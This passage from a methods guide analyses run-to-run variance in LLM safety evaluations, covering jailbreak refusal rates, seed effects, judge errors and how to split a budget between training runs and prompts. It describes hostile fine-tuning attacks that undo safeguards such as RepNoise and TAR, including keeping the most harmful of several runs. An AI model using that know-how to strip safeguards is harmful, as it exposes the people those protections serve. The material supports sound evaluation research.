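Chang and colleagues trained many more models, starting from 75 base models, which predict text but have not yet learned to follow instructions. The base models came from three runs of pretraining, the long first stage of training, on each of 25 data recipes (ways of selecting and mixing the training text). Chang and colleagues then gave every base model the same post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, under two seeds. Each of the resulting 150 models, all with a billion parameters, answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. A jailbreak prompt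 wraps a harmful request in a trick meant to get past the model's refusal.

The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in how often the models failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%. These shares are rough because there were only 25 recipes, and the 95% interval for the seed's share runs from 11% to 37%.

The seed's 19% share of the variance depends on how much everything else in the collection varies, so it doesn't show that the seed matters little. If Chang and colleagues had used 25 recipes that were more alike, the seed's share would have been larger even if it had moved the models' scores no further. A company that fine-tunes one released model uses a single recipe and a single pretraining run, so neither adds any variance to its repeated runs.

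The paper contains enough numbers to work out the seed's effect in percentage points. Among models from the same recipe, the non-refusal rate had a standard deviation of 3.44 points. That figure uses the judge's raw labels, for which the shares are slightly different: 31% for the pretraining run and 18% for the post-training seed. The seed's part of the variance within a recipe is therefore

(18 / (31 + 18)) × 3.44² ≈ 4.3

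and its square root is about 2.1 points. Decoding noise can explain almost none of this, because over 64,000 answers per model it amounts to at most 0.2 points.

The 2.1-point effect of the seed depends on the judge, which counted 52.8% of the answers as non-refusals. After labelling a sample by hand, the researchers put the rate at 27.8%. Their correction roughly halves every model's rate, so it would also reduce the effect of the seed to a little over one point. The seed's share of the variance hardly changes, rising from 18% to 19%. Readers who see only this share can't tell whether a new seed would move a safety score by one point or by ten.

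In the same experiment, Chang and colleagues compared one model from each of two recipes, and 23.4% of these pairs came out in a different order from the recipes' six-model averages. The recipe averages had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, nearly the same as the 3.44 points of noise in a single model. When real differences and noise are equally large and both follow a bell curve, such comparisons should give the wrong order a quarter of the time. Comparisons of fine-tuning methods should go wrong about as often if the real differences between methods are about as large as the spread between runs.

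### One seed, seven test sets

A smaller check in the same paper isolates the effect of the seed in a single training stage. The researchers started from one copy of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, that had already been trained to follow instructions. They ran only the last stage, which trains the model to prefer one of two answers, with three different seeds, then repeated the run with one of those seeds. The table gives the percentage of prompts that the resulting models refused.

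| Prompt set | Lowest and highest of three seeds | Difference between two runs with the same seed |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 88.3–91.2 | 0.2 |
| SORRY-Bench | 67.4–71.6 | 0.5 |
| HarmBench, plain requests | 61.6–64.6 | 0.4 |
| HarmBench, jailbreaks written by people | 49.9–55.6 | 1.6 |
| WildJailbreak | 46.6–52.9 | 0.1 |
| XSTest | 37.2–40.5 | 0.2 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 29.7–37.3 | 0.6 |

One of the three seeds gave the highest refusal rate on all seven test sets. A tester who had only that model would have seen its good StrongREJECT score confirmed on SORRY-Bench, HarmBench and WildJailbreak, without learning that the training run was a lucky one. More test sets can show whether a result depends on the choice of prompts, but not whether it depends on the seed.

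OR-Bench-Hard contains only harmless requests that sound dangerous, which a good model should answer. The model that refused harmful requests most often also refused these most often. In this experiment, changing the seed mostly made the model more or less cautious overall, so a run that looked safer also looked less helpful. On a plot of safety against helpfulness, this kind of random variation moves a point diagonally, in the direction a trade-off curve usually runs.

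Two models post-trained from the same base model also fail on nearly the same prompts. Across the 150 models, the correlation between two such models' failure rates on individual prompts was 0.984, after correcting for the noise from using 20 answers per prompt. For models from different pretraining runs on the same data, it was 0.811. The post-training seed could still change the overall failure rate, because correlation ignores differences in level. If one model failed 3 percentage points more often than the other on every prompt, their correlation would be 1.

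The high correlation makes a prompt-by-prompt comparison of two such runs especially precise, but the shift between the runs remains.

Small differences between the copies also matter more when someone looks for an extreme, such as the most effective attack. Of 91 attack templates, the one that worked best on one copy was also the best on the other in only 67% of pairs. When the two models came from different pretraining runs, this fell to 27%.

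### What a seed does and does not fix

Running the same code with the same seed does not produce exactly the same model. Graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding errors. In short trials by Chang and colleagues, two post-training runs with identical seeds showed the same training error for two steps and then diverged.

The drift was mild in post-training, as the last column of the table shows. The team also post-trained twelve models a second time with the same seeds but divided the work differently among the processors. No refusal rate on any prompt set moved by more than 2.3 points. The drift grew much larger in pretraining, which lasts much longer. A base model pretrained again from its original seed ended up almost as far from the original, measured by its weights, as a base model with another seed.

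Fixing the seed therefore helps with finding bugs and lets others check a result approximately. It doesn't make the result more representative, because the order of examples that seed 42 produces is as arbitrary as any other.

### When repeats disagree about whether a safeguard works

The largest spread comes from safeguards designed to survive hostile fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) repeated published tests of two of them, RepNoise and TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance). RepNoise pushes a model's internal representation of harmful answers towards random noise, so that later training cannot easily bring those answers back. TAR trains a model to keep hazardous knowledge suppressed even when someone fine-tunes it to recover that knowledge. Both sets of developers had tried to undo their own protection and reported that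 it largely held. Qi and colleagues used the developers' models and code and ran each test five times, with a new seed each time.

The published harmfulness scores for RepNoise fell within the range of the five repeats, but in some settings the worst repeat was about as harmful as the same model without RepNoise.

The TAR tests used multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25% and a high score means that the safeguard has failed. In the developers' three tests, the model scored near 25% after two of the attacks and about 45% after the other. These scores also fell within the range of the repeats, but at least one repeat of each test exceeded 60%, which is close to the model's score without TAR. So in two of the tests, the result ranged from complete success for the safeguard to almost complete failure, depending on the seed.

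The developers had reported results that their methods really do produce. For RepNoise, they could not have noticed the variation between runs, because their code did not shuffle the training examples and used greedy decoding, so every rerun gave about the same score. Such consistency can easily be mistaken for precision. Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, later found that a software library had overridden their random seeds. Anyone who repeats a run should therefore check that the order of the examples or the starting weights of the adapter actually changed.

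When results vary this much, an average can mislead. If some runs end near 25% and others above 60%, a mean of 45% may not be close to any of them. The relevant figure also depends on who is training the model. Someone who wants to remove a safeguard can train several times and keep the most harmful model, so the worst run matters most. A company that fine-tunes on its own harmless data usually trains once and ships the result, so it needs to know how often bad runs occur, which five repeats can estimate only roughly.

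### Where the spread is small

Other methods give much steadier results. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model against a second model that keeps generating new attacks, and rewards the first for resisting them. The paper compares DACE with MAGIC, an earlier method of the same kind, using three seeds for each on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts, the three MAGIC models gave harmful answers to 18.1%, 19.8% and 21.2%, and the three DACE models to 6.2%, 6.8% and 7.6%. The averages are 12.8 points apart, while the standard deviations are 1.55 points for MAGIC and 0.70 for DACE.

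The paper describes its main safety margins as one to two orders of magnitude larger than the seed spread, which overstates them. It compares each margin with the larger of the two standard deviations, and by that measure the four margins it lists are 3 to 10 times as large. The WildJailbreak margin is still convincing, because even the worst DACE run is far safer than the best MAGIC run.

The seeds also showed where the methods do not differ. On the harmless part of XSTest, the average shares of requests that MAGIC and DACE answered across three seeds differ by 0.03 points, with standard deviations of 0.49 and 0.23, and Yu and colleagues treat the difference as noise. The published single runs, in which MAGIC answered 94.5% and DACE 94.0%, had suggested that DACE's extra safety came with slightly more refusals of harmless requests. On a harder set of 250 harmless prompts from WildJailbreak,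 however, all three DACE models answered more than any MAGIC model did. The average gap is 2.2 points, or five or six prompts.

Given the same standard deviations, some of the paper's other claims are doubtful. To explain the 13-point difference between the published MAGIC model and DACE, Yu and colleagues added DACE's components one at a time, with a single run for each step. They attribute 2.0 points to the first component, 2.8 to the second and 8.2 to the third. If these runs vary about as much as the repeated ones, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 1 to 2 points from the seed alone. The seed could easily account for the 2.0 points but is unlikely to account for the 8.2.

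A small spread across seeds also doesn't show whether the judge is right. The judge that scored these runs had also supplied the reward during training. When GPT-4o judged one model from each method on the same WildJailbreak prompts, the rates were 26.2% for MAGIC and 25.7% for DACE, a gap of 0.5 points instead of 12.8. With a third judge, WildGuard, the rates were 46.7% and 25.7%, a gap of 21.0 points. More seeds would have made the estimate of each gap more precise, but wouldn't have shown which was correct.

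*MIXAT* (2025) reports a gain too large to be likely to come from seed noise alone. The method trains a model on reworded harmful requests and also perturbs the model's internal numerical representations of them. When Zephyr-7B was trained this way, at least one of several attacks succeeded for 15% of the harmful requests. For an earlier method, CAT, the figure was 70% with a published model and 67.5% with a retrained one. Comparing the two CAT models gives a rough idea of how much results vary when the method is repeated, though retraining by another team can change more than the seed. The two differ by only 2.5 points on this combined score but by up to 15 points on single attacks.

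The comparisons within the *MIXAT* family are much less reliable. Two variants scored 22.5% and 7.5%, while the main version scored 15%. The scores move in steps of 2.5 points, as they would on a 40-prompt test, so each variant differs from the main version by only three prompts.

### Skill scores move too

Yu and colleagues also measured general skill for all six models, and the spread depended heavily on the test. On MMLU, which has about 15,000 multiple-choice questions, every model scored between 73.5% and 73.6%. IFEval tests whether a model follows about 500 precise instructions, such as a word limit. The three MAGIC models scored 72.1%, 74.5% and 75.6% on it, a slightly wider range than the same models showed on WildJailbreak safety. In the paper's main comparison, which used single runs, DACE was ahead by 0.2 points on IFEval, a gap too small to be meaningful given the 3.5-point spread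 among the MAGIC models.

Each row below gives one run's skill score and its safety score on WildJailbreak. Together, the scores show how variation between runs affects a plot of skill against safety.

| Run | Skill (IFEval) | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, seed 3 | 72.1 | 81.9 |
| MAGIC, seed 1 | 74.5 | 80.2 |
| MAGIC, seed 2 | 75.6 | 78.8 |
| DACE, seed 3 | 74.3 | 92.4 |
| DACE, seed 1 | 74.7 | 93.2 |
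| DACE, seed 2 | 76.2 | 93.8 |

The three MAGIC runs used the same settings, yet every gain in skill among them comes with a loss of safety. None dominates another, so a line through them would look like a plausible frontier. The three DACE runs show the opposite pattern. The most skilful run is also the safest, so it dominates the other two. Neither pattern is surprising, because three points with unrelated skill and safety scores form a clean trade-off one time in six and a clean chain of dominance one time in six. A researcher who had given the MAGIC runs three different shares of safety data, with no real effect on either score, could have published the same three points as a trade-off.

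Average skill over many tests varies less between seeds than safety does. Chang and colleagues scored base models on ten standard skill tests before any safety training. Across pretraining seeds, the average score had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. After post-training, differences between pretraining runs contributed about 2.7 points of variation to the non-refusal rate on jailbreaks, by the same calculation as for the post-training seed. The skill figure is smaller partly because averaging ten tests smooths out the variation in each one. A frontier plot usually shows a single task, so its skill axis is likely to be noisier than the ten-test average suggests.

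All of these tests measure general ability. Fine-tuning for a company's help desk or for school mathematics targets one skill, and the spread on that skill can only be measured by repeating the fine-tuning and testing each run on the task itself.

### What goes with a large spread

The next table converts the measurements to approximate standard deviations between runs, in percentage points. Where a study gives only a range, the conversion assumes the results follow a bell curve. This assumption is poor for TAR, so its entry shows only the rough scale.

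| Training repeated | Runs per group | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Fraser and colleagues, harmless data | 5 | 2–3 |
| Cao and colleagues, harmless data, typical case | 3 | 3 |
| Chang and colleagues, safety training | 2 | 2 |
| Yu and colleagues, MAGIC | 3 | 1.6 |
| Yu and colleagues, DACE | 3 | 0.7 |
| Qi and colleagues, attacks on TAR | 5 | about 15 |

Each entry is uncertain. A standard deviation estimated from three runs has a 95% interval from about half to six times the estimate, so the entries for MAGIC and DACE could easily be in the wrong order. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also produce a spread larger than 3 points, since the widest range that Cao and colleagues found across three seeds was 26 points.

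Rates in the middle of the scale tend to vary more than rates near either end. This is expected, because a model that refuses nearly everything has few prompts on which a slightly different training run could change the outcome. The results mostly agree. In the OLMo check, the refusal rate on StrongREJECT was about 90% and moved by 3 points between seeds, while the rate on WildJailbreak was about 50% and moved by 6. XSTest is an exception, with a rate near 40% that moved by only 3 points. The pattern may also explain why DACE looks steadier than MAGIC. DACE's standard deviation is 10% of its average harmful-response rate and MAGIC's is 8%, so DACE's runs are closer together mainly because they are all closer to zero.

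Training instability is the explanation for this variation with the most direct evidence, though that evidence comes from only one safeguard, TAR. In Qi and colleagues' plots, training error jumped sharply in the first few steps of attacks whose results varied widely. When they changed the training to avoid the jump, the results varied much less. They suspect that the jump sometimes damages the model so badly that it cannot recover the suppressed knowledge, and that this accounts for part of TAR's apparent strength. Such a jump is easy to look for in any fine-tuning run and is a good reason to repeat the run before trusting its score.

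The evidence that small models vary more is weak. Fraser and colleagues found their widest gap in the one-billion-parameter Llama rather than the larger Mistral, but those models differ in much besides size. The largest spread of all came from TAR, on an eight-billion-parameter model. Chang and colleagues also post-trained models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, and two copies of one base model agreed about as closely, prompt by prompt, as they did at one billion. None of these repeated-seed experiments used a model with more than eight billion parameters, so they don't show how much the much larger commercial models would vary.

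In the running example, the 4-point gap between methods A and B has a standard error of 1.65 points from the choice of prompts alone. Suppose each method's results also have a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds. The difference between one run of A and one run of B then has a standard error of √(2² + 2² + 1.65²), or 3.3 points, and the 95% interval for the gap between the methods runs from about −2.4 to 10.4 points. With DACE's standard deviation of 0.7 points instead, the interval would run from 0.2 to 7.8 and just exclude zero. Whether the interval excludes zero therefore depends on the seed standard deviation, and the published values differ too much to borrow one with confidence.

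## How many runs, prompts and samples to use

A laboratory that wants to compare methods has to measure its own run-to-run variance. It must then divide its budget among training runs, test prompts and repeated answers to each prompt. Each of these reduces a different part of the error.

### Four parts of the variance

Suppose a laboratory trains one method R times with different seeds, puts the same N prompts to every run and samples K answers to each prompt. The average over all the answers is its estimate of the method's harmful-response rate. The variance of that estimate is

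run variance/R + prompt variance/N + run-by-prompt variance/(R × N) + decoding variance/(R × N × K)

Run variance is the variation in true rate between runs, where a run's true rate is its rate over the whole pool of possible prompts. A seed that makes the model more cautious in general adds to it. Prompt variance arises because some prompts draw a harmful answer from almost every run and others from almost none. Run-by-prompt variance arises because the seed also changes which prompts a model fails on. One run might write an insult but refuse to forge a prescription, while another does the opposite. Decoding variance is the variation that remains when the same run answers the same prompt again.

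The formula divides each term by its number of independent draws. Five runs tested on 400 prompts give 2,000 answers but only five draws of the seed. Adding prompts therefore shrinks the last three terms but not the first.

Miller's analysis compares two fixed models, so it accounts for variance from prompts and decoding but not from training runs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, warns that testing repeated training runs on the same questions does not reveal the prompt variance. A paper that reports only the spread across seeds therefore leaves out prompt variance.

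Wang lists training seeds among the sources of "prediction noise", together with the random sampling of answers. But a single run answers all the questions, so the effect of its seed is shared across the answers and does not average out, as it would if a newly trained model answered each question. Wang compared two training curves that started from the same checkpoint, using the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With one prediction per task, the gap between the curves was 1.7 standard errors, and averaging over five neighbouring checkpoints raised it to 3.5. This is good evidence that one curve was better than the other. But neighbouring checkpoints come from the same run, so averaging them cannot show how a second run of either recipe would have turned out.

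### Estimating the parts

A laboratory can estimate the parts of the variance if it tests every run on every prompt and keeps the label for each response. Suppose it trains a model five times with a hypothetical method C and tests each run once on the same 400 prompts. The five harmful-response rates are 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16%, which have a variance of 10 squared percentage points.

Part of that variance comes from the limited number of prompts. To find out how much, the laboratory counts how many of the five runs failed on each prompt. Suppose 305 prompts drew no harmful answer, 40 drew one, 15 drew two, 10 drew three, 10 drew four and 20 drew five. A prompt with h harmful answers out of five has a variance across runs of h(5 − h)/20. The average over all 400 prompts is 0.044. If the runs differed only by independent changes on single prompts, their rates would have a variance of 0.044/400,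 or 1.1 squared points. The rest reflects real differences between runs:

run variance = N/(N − 1) × (variance of the run rates − average variance within a prompt/N)

This gives 8.9 squared points, a standard deviation of 3.0 points. The uncorrected value was 3.2.

The prompt variance is the variance of the prompts' averages over the five runs, minus a small correction for the noise left in them. The table shows how much each part contributes to the error in method C's average rate of 12%.

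| Part | Variance of one answer | Divide by | Contribution, squared points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 0.0009 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Prompt | 0.0622 | 400 | 1.6 |
| Run-by-prompt and decoding | 0.0429 | 2,000 | 0.2 |

The standard error is the square root of the sum, or 1.9 points. Run variance is less than 1% of the variance of a single answer, but it contributes half of the error in the final score because it is averaged over only five runs.

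With one answer per prompt, a laboratory cannot separate run-by-prompt variance from decoding variance. It can still calculate the standard error, because both variances are then divided by the same number. To find out whether more answers per prompt would help, it needs at least two answers to each prompt from each run. The variance between answers from the same run to the same prompt is the decoding variance. With few runs, the estimated run variance can be negative. It is then usually set to zero, but this does not show that the runs are equally safe.

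### Is the spread between runs an artefact?

The correction was small in method C, but it removes almost all of the variance between runs in a case reported by Jordan (2023) in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*. He trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled pictures, 60,000 times at each of four training lengths. At the longest training length, the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points of accuracy, and the standard deviation was 0.15 points.

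Jordan then split the 10,000 test pictures into halves. If some runs were truly better, those that did well on one half should also have done well on the other. The best quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. Each run's errors looked like independent coin tosses, one per picture, with a different bias for each picture. This assumption alone predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 points in test accuracy. Jordan's formula, used above for method C, gave a standard deviation of 0.033 points for the runs' true accuracies. He also proved that the variance measured on a finite test set overestimates the true variance between runs on average.

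If safety scores behaved this way, run variance would be close to zero. One run would represent its method well, and a laboratory could add more prompts instead of more runs, which take more compute.

Jordan found two exceptions. When he fine-tuned the language model BERT-large 1,000 times on a small task, the standard deviation on the test set was 2.24 points, and still 2.08 after the correction. The true standard deviation was also higher when the test pictures differed in kind from the training pictures. For classifiers trained on photographs, it was 0.034 points on ordinary test photographs and 0.257 on sketches. Testing safety after fine-tuning on harmless data resembles both exceptions, because it involves a fine-tuned language model and a kind of prompt missing from the fine-tuning data. Jordan does not know why a shift in the test data has this effect, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

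An upper limit on the variance between runs helps to judge published results. If the runs share one true rate p and each answers the N prompts once, the variance between them cannot exceed p(1 − p)/N. The variance reaches this limit only if all prompts are equally likely to draw a harmful answer, and real prompts are not. The table compares the limit with the measured spreads, all as standard deviations in percentage points.

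| Training repeated | Prompts | Between runs | Most that the finite test set explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, safety training | 3,212 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Yu and colleagues, MAGIC | 2,000 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Yu and colleagues, DACE | 2,000 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Cao and colleagues, typical case | 288 | 3 | 2.9 |
| Cao and colleagues, widest case | 288 | 15 | 2.9 |
| Fraser and colleagues, widest case | 440 | 4 | 2.0 |

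The results of Chang and colleagues are the clearest evidence that the difference between runs is not an artefact. The correlation of 0.984 between models that differ only in their post-training seed implies a run-by-prompt part of less than 0.1 point on 3,212 prompts. Decoding noise is also tiny, so nearly all of the 2.1 points is a real difference between runs. The OLMo check supports this, because one seed came out highest on all seven test sets. That would happen only about once in 729 times if a seed's effect on scores did not carry over between test sets.

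The totals are not enough to answer the question for DACE or for the typical case in Cao and colleagues. The widest case in Cao and colleagues is far wider than chance could produce with 288 prompts.

Fraser and colleagues' widest gap, 9 points over five runs, is harder to interpret. It suggests a standard deviation near 4 points, while the finite test set alone would produce one of at most 2 points. Subtracting the test set's variance from the total leaves a standard deviation between runs of at least 3.3 points, so Jordan's explanation seems at first to fail here too.

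But this gap is the widest among 40 groups of runs, counting both decoding temperatures. If the finite test set alone gave every group a standard deviation of 2 points, a given group would have a range of 9 points or more about 1% of the time. The chance of at least one such range among 40 independent groups would be nearly 40%. The groups are not independent, which lowers the chance somewhat, but the widest gap alone is not enough to rule out an artefact of the finite test set.

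The answer depends on how consistently the runs fail on the same prompts. If differences between prompts account for half the variance of a single model answer, the finite test set explains only 1.4 points. A 9-point range would then be very unlikely, even for the widest of the 40 groups. Checking the labels for each prompt and run would settle this without any new training. Applying Jordan's formula to all 40 groups and averaging the results would remove the bias from looking only at the widest group. His split-half test would also work, with five prompts from each of SORRY-Bench's 44 categories in each half.

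### Methods A and B with more runs

In the running example, the 4-point gap between method A's checkpoint and method B's had a paired standard error of 1.65 points. Suppose now that each method's runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, as method C's did. The standard error of the difference between the methods is

√(3²/R + 3²/R + 1.65²)

With one run per method, the standard error of the gap between two methods is about 4.6 points. Two equally safe methods would show a gap of at least 4 points in nearly 40% of such comparisons. Unlimited prompts would reduce the standard error only to 4.2 points.

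The next table gives the result for more runs, assuming the gap stays at 4 points. Its last column shows the smallest true gap for which the 95% interval would exclude zero in 80% of experiments. That gap is 2.8 standard errors, as in Miller's formula for planning a test, but here the standard error also includes run variance.

| Runs per method | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap | Gap found 80% of the time |
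|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | −4.9 to 12.9 | 13 |
| 3 | 3.0 | −1.8 to 9.8 | 8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | −0.9 to 8.9 | 7 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 0.3 to 7.7 | 5 |

It would take 13 runs per method for the interval to exclude zero. With three runs, which many researchers would consider careful, the interval would still include zero. Three runs are still worth doing because they cut the standard error by a third and would reveal a gap of 8 points or more in most cases.

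These intervals assume that the standard deviation between runs is known to be 3 points. A laboratory that estimates it from the same three or five runs needs wider intervals. The table is also too cautious in one way, because it holds the paired prompt part of the standard error at 1.65 points. Some of that part comes from run-by-prompt and decoding variance, which more runs would also average out. If A and B had as much of this variance as method C, the standard error with 20 runs would be about 1.3 points instead of 1.9. With only one run per method, a laboratory can't estimate how far additional runs would reduce the 1.65 points.

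### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose two methods are compared using R runs each, with every run tested once on the same N prompts. If training a run costs t, and getting and judging one answer costs g, the total cost is 2R(t + gN). The variance of the measured gap between the methods is roughly 2S²/R + W/N, where S is the standard deviation between runs and W is the variance of the prompt-by-prompt differences between the methods.

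A budget is well divided when the last dollar spent on runs reduces this variance as much as the last dollar spent on prompts. One more run per method costs 2(t + gN) and lowers the variance by about 2S²/R². One more prompt costs 2Rg, since every run has to answer it, and lowers the variance by about W/N². Setting the two reductions per dollar equal gives

(2S²/R) / (W/N) = (t + gN) / gN

The left side is the variance from runs divided by the variance from prompts. The right side is the full cost of a run divided by the cost of testing it. If testing makes up a tenth of the full cost of each run, prompts should contribute a tenth as much variance as runs do. So when training costs much more than testing, a lab should add prompts until they contribute little to the error, and spend the rest of its budget on runs.

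Suppose one run in the running example costs as much as 20,000 judged answers, and the laboratory can afford about five runs per method. With W at 0.108, the rule gives about 2,600 prompts. Going from 400 prompts to 2,600 raises the total cost by 11% and lowers the standard error from 2.5 to 2.0 points. Spending the same extra money on runs would add about half a run per method and lower the standard error only to 2.4 points.

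W is unknown before the test, but Wang found that on most skill tests, the variance of the paired differences between two models is about p(1 − p), where p is one model's score. In the running example, this rule of thumb gives 0.106 from A's rate and 0.074 from B's. Wang's data cover skill tests, so the rule is only a starting point for planning refusal tests.

In practice, a training run can take far more than 20,000 times as much compute as an answer. Chang and colleagues spent an average of 29.9 GPU-hours on post-training each one-billion-parameter model and 1.87 on generating and judging its answers. Those 1.87 hours covered about 124,500 answers, so one training run took as much compute as roughly two million answers. At that ratio, compute hardly limits the number of prompts, and the main limit is the supply of good ones. However, Chang and colleagues' post-training used more than a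 million examples, and a brief fine-tuning run takes much less compute. Qi, Zeng and colleagues' ten-example attack is cheap enough that there is little reason to economise on runs.

New prompts usually reduce variance more than extra answers to the same prompts, because they shrink both the prompt and the decoding parts. In an example of Miller's, where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, collecting two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third. Four answers cut it by half, six cut it by five-ninths, and no number cuts it by more than two-thirds. Doubling the number of questions cuts it by half. Chang and colleagues' jailbreak tests come close to this example, since decoding accounts for slightly more than half the variance of a single answer at temperature 1 (calculated from their published figures).

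Sampling several answers per prompt is worthwhile when no more prompts are available, and it may matter more for skill than for safety. Wang found that when two models answer the same skill questions, the noise from decoding usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. On the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, comparing models problem by problem and averaging repeated answers together reduced the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. With several training runs, though, each prompt already gets several answers, so one per run is usually enough.

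A claim about many base models needs runs on more than one of them, because adding post-training seeds cannot remove the error that comes from using a particular base model. Chang and colleagues calculated the standard error of estimating the average non-refusal rate for one pretraining data recipe from a few models. With one base model and one post-training seed, it is 3.44 points. Four seeds on one base model lower it to 2.93, while two base models with one seed each lower it to 2.43 with half as many post-training runs.

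### When repeated runs seem unaffordable

The usual objection to doing this many runs is the cost. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini once through OpenAI's service cost Fraser and colleagues $37.95 on Dolly and $17.42 on Alpaca, whose examples are shorter. They trained models with five seeds only on Alpaca, the cheaper dataset, and saw a large variance there.

At those prices, two methods with five runs each cost $174 on Alpaca and $380 on Dolly. A frontier comparison with six settings per method and five runs per setting would need 60 runs and cost $1,045 on Alpaca or $2,277 on Dolly, compared with $209 or $455 for one run per setting. Many laboratories can afford that, so the objection is weak for small models, though it is much stronger for large models, long safety training and frontiers with many settings.

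In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with about 36 billion parameters to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4% on a test of 1,000 questions, a standard deviation of 4.4 points (95% interval 2.3 to 27.7). They calculated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 runs per variant, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points about 40. They could not afford either. Yet they report that the seed check took one additional training run and overturned five conclusions they had already written down. Even a repeat that is too small to settle a comparison can show that a single-run result is unreliable.

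The simplest way to save runs is to test fewer settings. Twelve runs can cover twelve settings once or four settings three times each. Testing only four settings gives a coarser frontier, and the best trade-off may lie between them. But with twelve unrepeated points, some bends and dominated points may be only noise, so the extra detail is often of little use.

Fraser and colleagues raise the related question of whether to do one run on each of five models or five runs on one model. For a claim about a method in general, using five models is often better, provided that both methods run on each. The five differences between the methods then vary with both seed and model, and their standard error covers both sources of variation. Five runs on one model are better for learning how consistent the method is on that model. Reporting the five single-run comparisons as five separate wins would be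 a mistake.

Another option is to measure the run variance on a smaller model, but its standard deviation is a weak guide to that of the full-size model. In Jordan's experiments, the true standard deviation was 0.21 points for BERT-base and 2.08 for BERT-large. The number of runs needed grows with the variance, so a plan based on BERT-base would have called for about a hundredth of the runs that BERT-large needed. The smaller model can also vary more than the larger one. Chang and colleagues post-trained twelve models at each of three sizes, using three pretraining runs and four seeds. The non-refusal rates spanned 6 points at 150 million parameters, 14 at 300 million and 6 at one billion. A pilot on a smaller model is still useful for finding faults in the procedure.

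Borrowing a standard deviation from another paper requires no extra runs, but it assumes that the two experiments are equally noisy. Kirouane and Petrocheilos say that applying their figure to other model families is an assumption. The figure may not even apply to another measurement on the same models. In their low-scoring run, 41% of answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, while the typical length of the reasoning hardly changed. A standard deviation for accuracy therefore can't replace one for safety.

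*Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes a substitute that needs only one run, the variation in score between its last few checkpoints. But these checkpoints all share one seed, and they will be nearly identical if the training steps become very small towards the end. The estimate can then be close to zero even when another seed would have produced a very different model.

A better compromise is to run each setting twice and pool the variance estimates. Two runs at one setting give a very poor estimate of the standard deviation, but pairs at twelve settings give one whose 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.7 times its value, far narrower than for three runs at a single setting. Pooling assumes that all settings are about equally noisy, which is doubtful when some harmful-response rates are near zero and others near 50%, so it is safer to pool settings with similar rates.

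Researchers with only one run per method can still calculate how small the standard deviation between runs would have to be for their conclusion to hold. For methods A and B, the 95% interval excludes zero only if that standard deviation is below about 0.85 points. Among the published repeats of safety scores in the table above, only DACE's standard deviation, 0.7, is that low.

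## Judge errors and incoherent answers

More prompts and training runs average out random errors, but not errors that the judge makes every time it grades a certain kind of answer. If a judge classifies long-winded refusals as help, adding prompts will narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value.

### From the true rate to the observed rate

Two numbers describe a judge that sorts answers into harmful and safe. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of truly harmful answers that it labels harmful. Its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of truly safe answers that it labels harmful. "Truly" here means according to careful human readers. If the true harmful-response rate is p, the observed rate is

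q = sp + f(1 − p)

If a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a model that answers 8% of prompts harmfully will score 11.8%. With 40,000 prompts, the confidence interval would run from 11.5% to 12.1%, which excludes the true rate of 8%. A model that never gives a harmful answer would score 5%.

False alarms matter most for safe models, because nearly all of their answers are safe and the judge can wrongly flag any of them. False alarms and missed unsafe answers cancel only when the true unsafe rate p equals f/(f + 1 − s), where f is the share of safe answers the judge wrongly flags and s is the share of unsafe answers it catches. For this judge, that value is one third. The observed unsafe rate is too high when p is below it and too low when p is above it.

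Solving the equation for p gives the correction:

p = (q − f)/(s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges. The judge must do better than chance, so that s is larger than f. If the two are close, dividing by their difference magnifies every error in the other numbers.

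False-alarm rates can be far above 5% in practice. When Chang and colleagues gave jailbreak prompts to twelve of their models, the judge WildGuard classified about half of the answers as non-refusals. A hand-labelled sample suggests that about 40% of those were really refusals, which would mean WildGuard mislabelled roughly 25% to 30% of the real refusals. Beyer and colleagues point out that false alarms also accumulate in tests that give an attacker many tries. With a false-alarm rate of only 2%, there is a one in three chance that at least one of 20 independent safe answers to a prompt will be counted as a successful attack.

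### Two equally safe methods that look different

In the running example, the judge labelled 48 of method A's 400 answers harmful and 32 of method B's. Suppose careful readers would find 30 harmful answers from each. A's model refuses at length, restating the request and explaining why it is dangerous, while B's declines in one sentence. The judge misses three harmful answers from each model, but it wrongly labels 21 of A's refusals harmful and only 5 of B's.

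| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers labelled harmful | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Safe answers labelled harmful | 21 of 370 | 5 of 370 |
| All answers labelled harmful | 48 of 400 | 32 of 400 |
| Observed rate | 12% | 8% |
| True rate | 7.5% | 7.5% |

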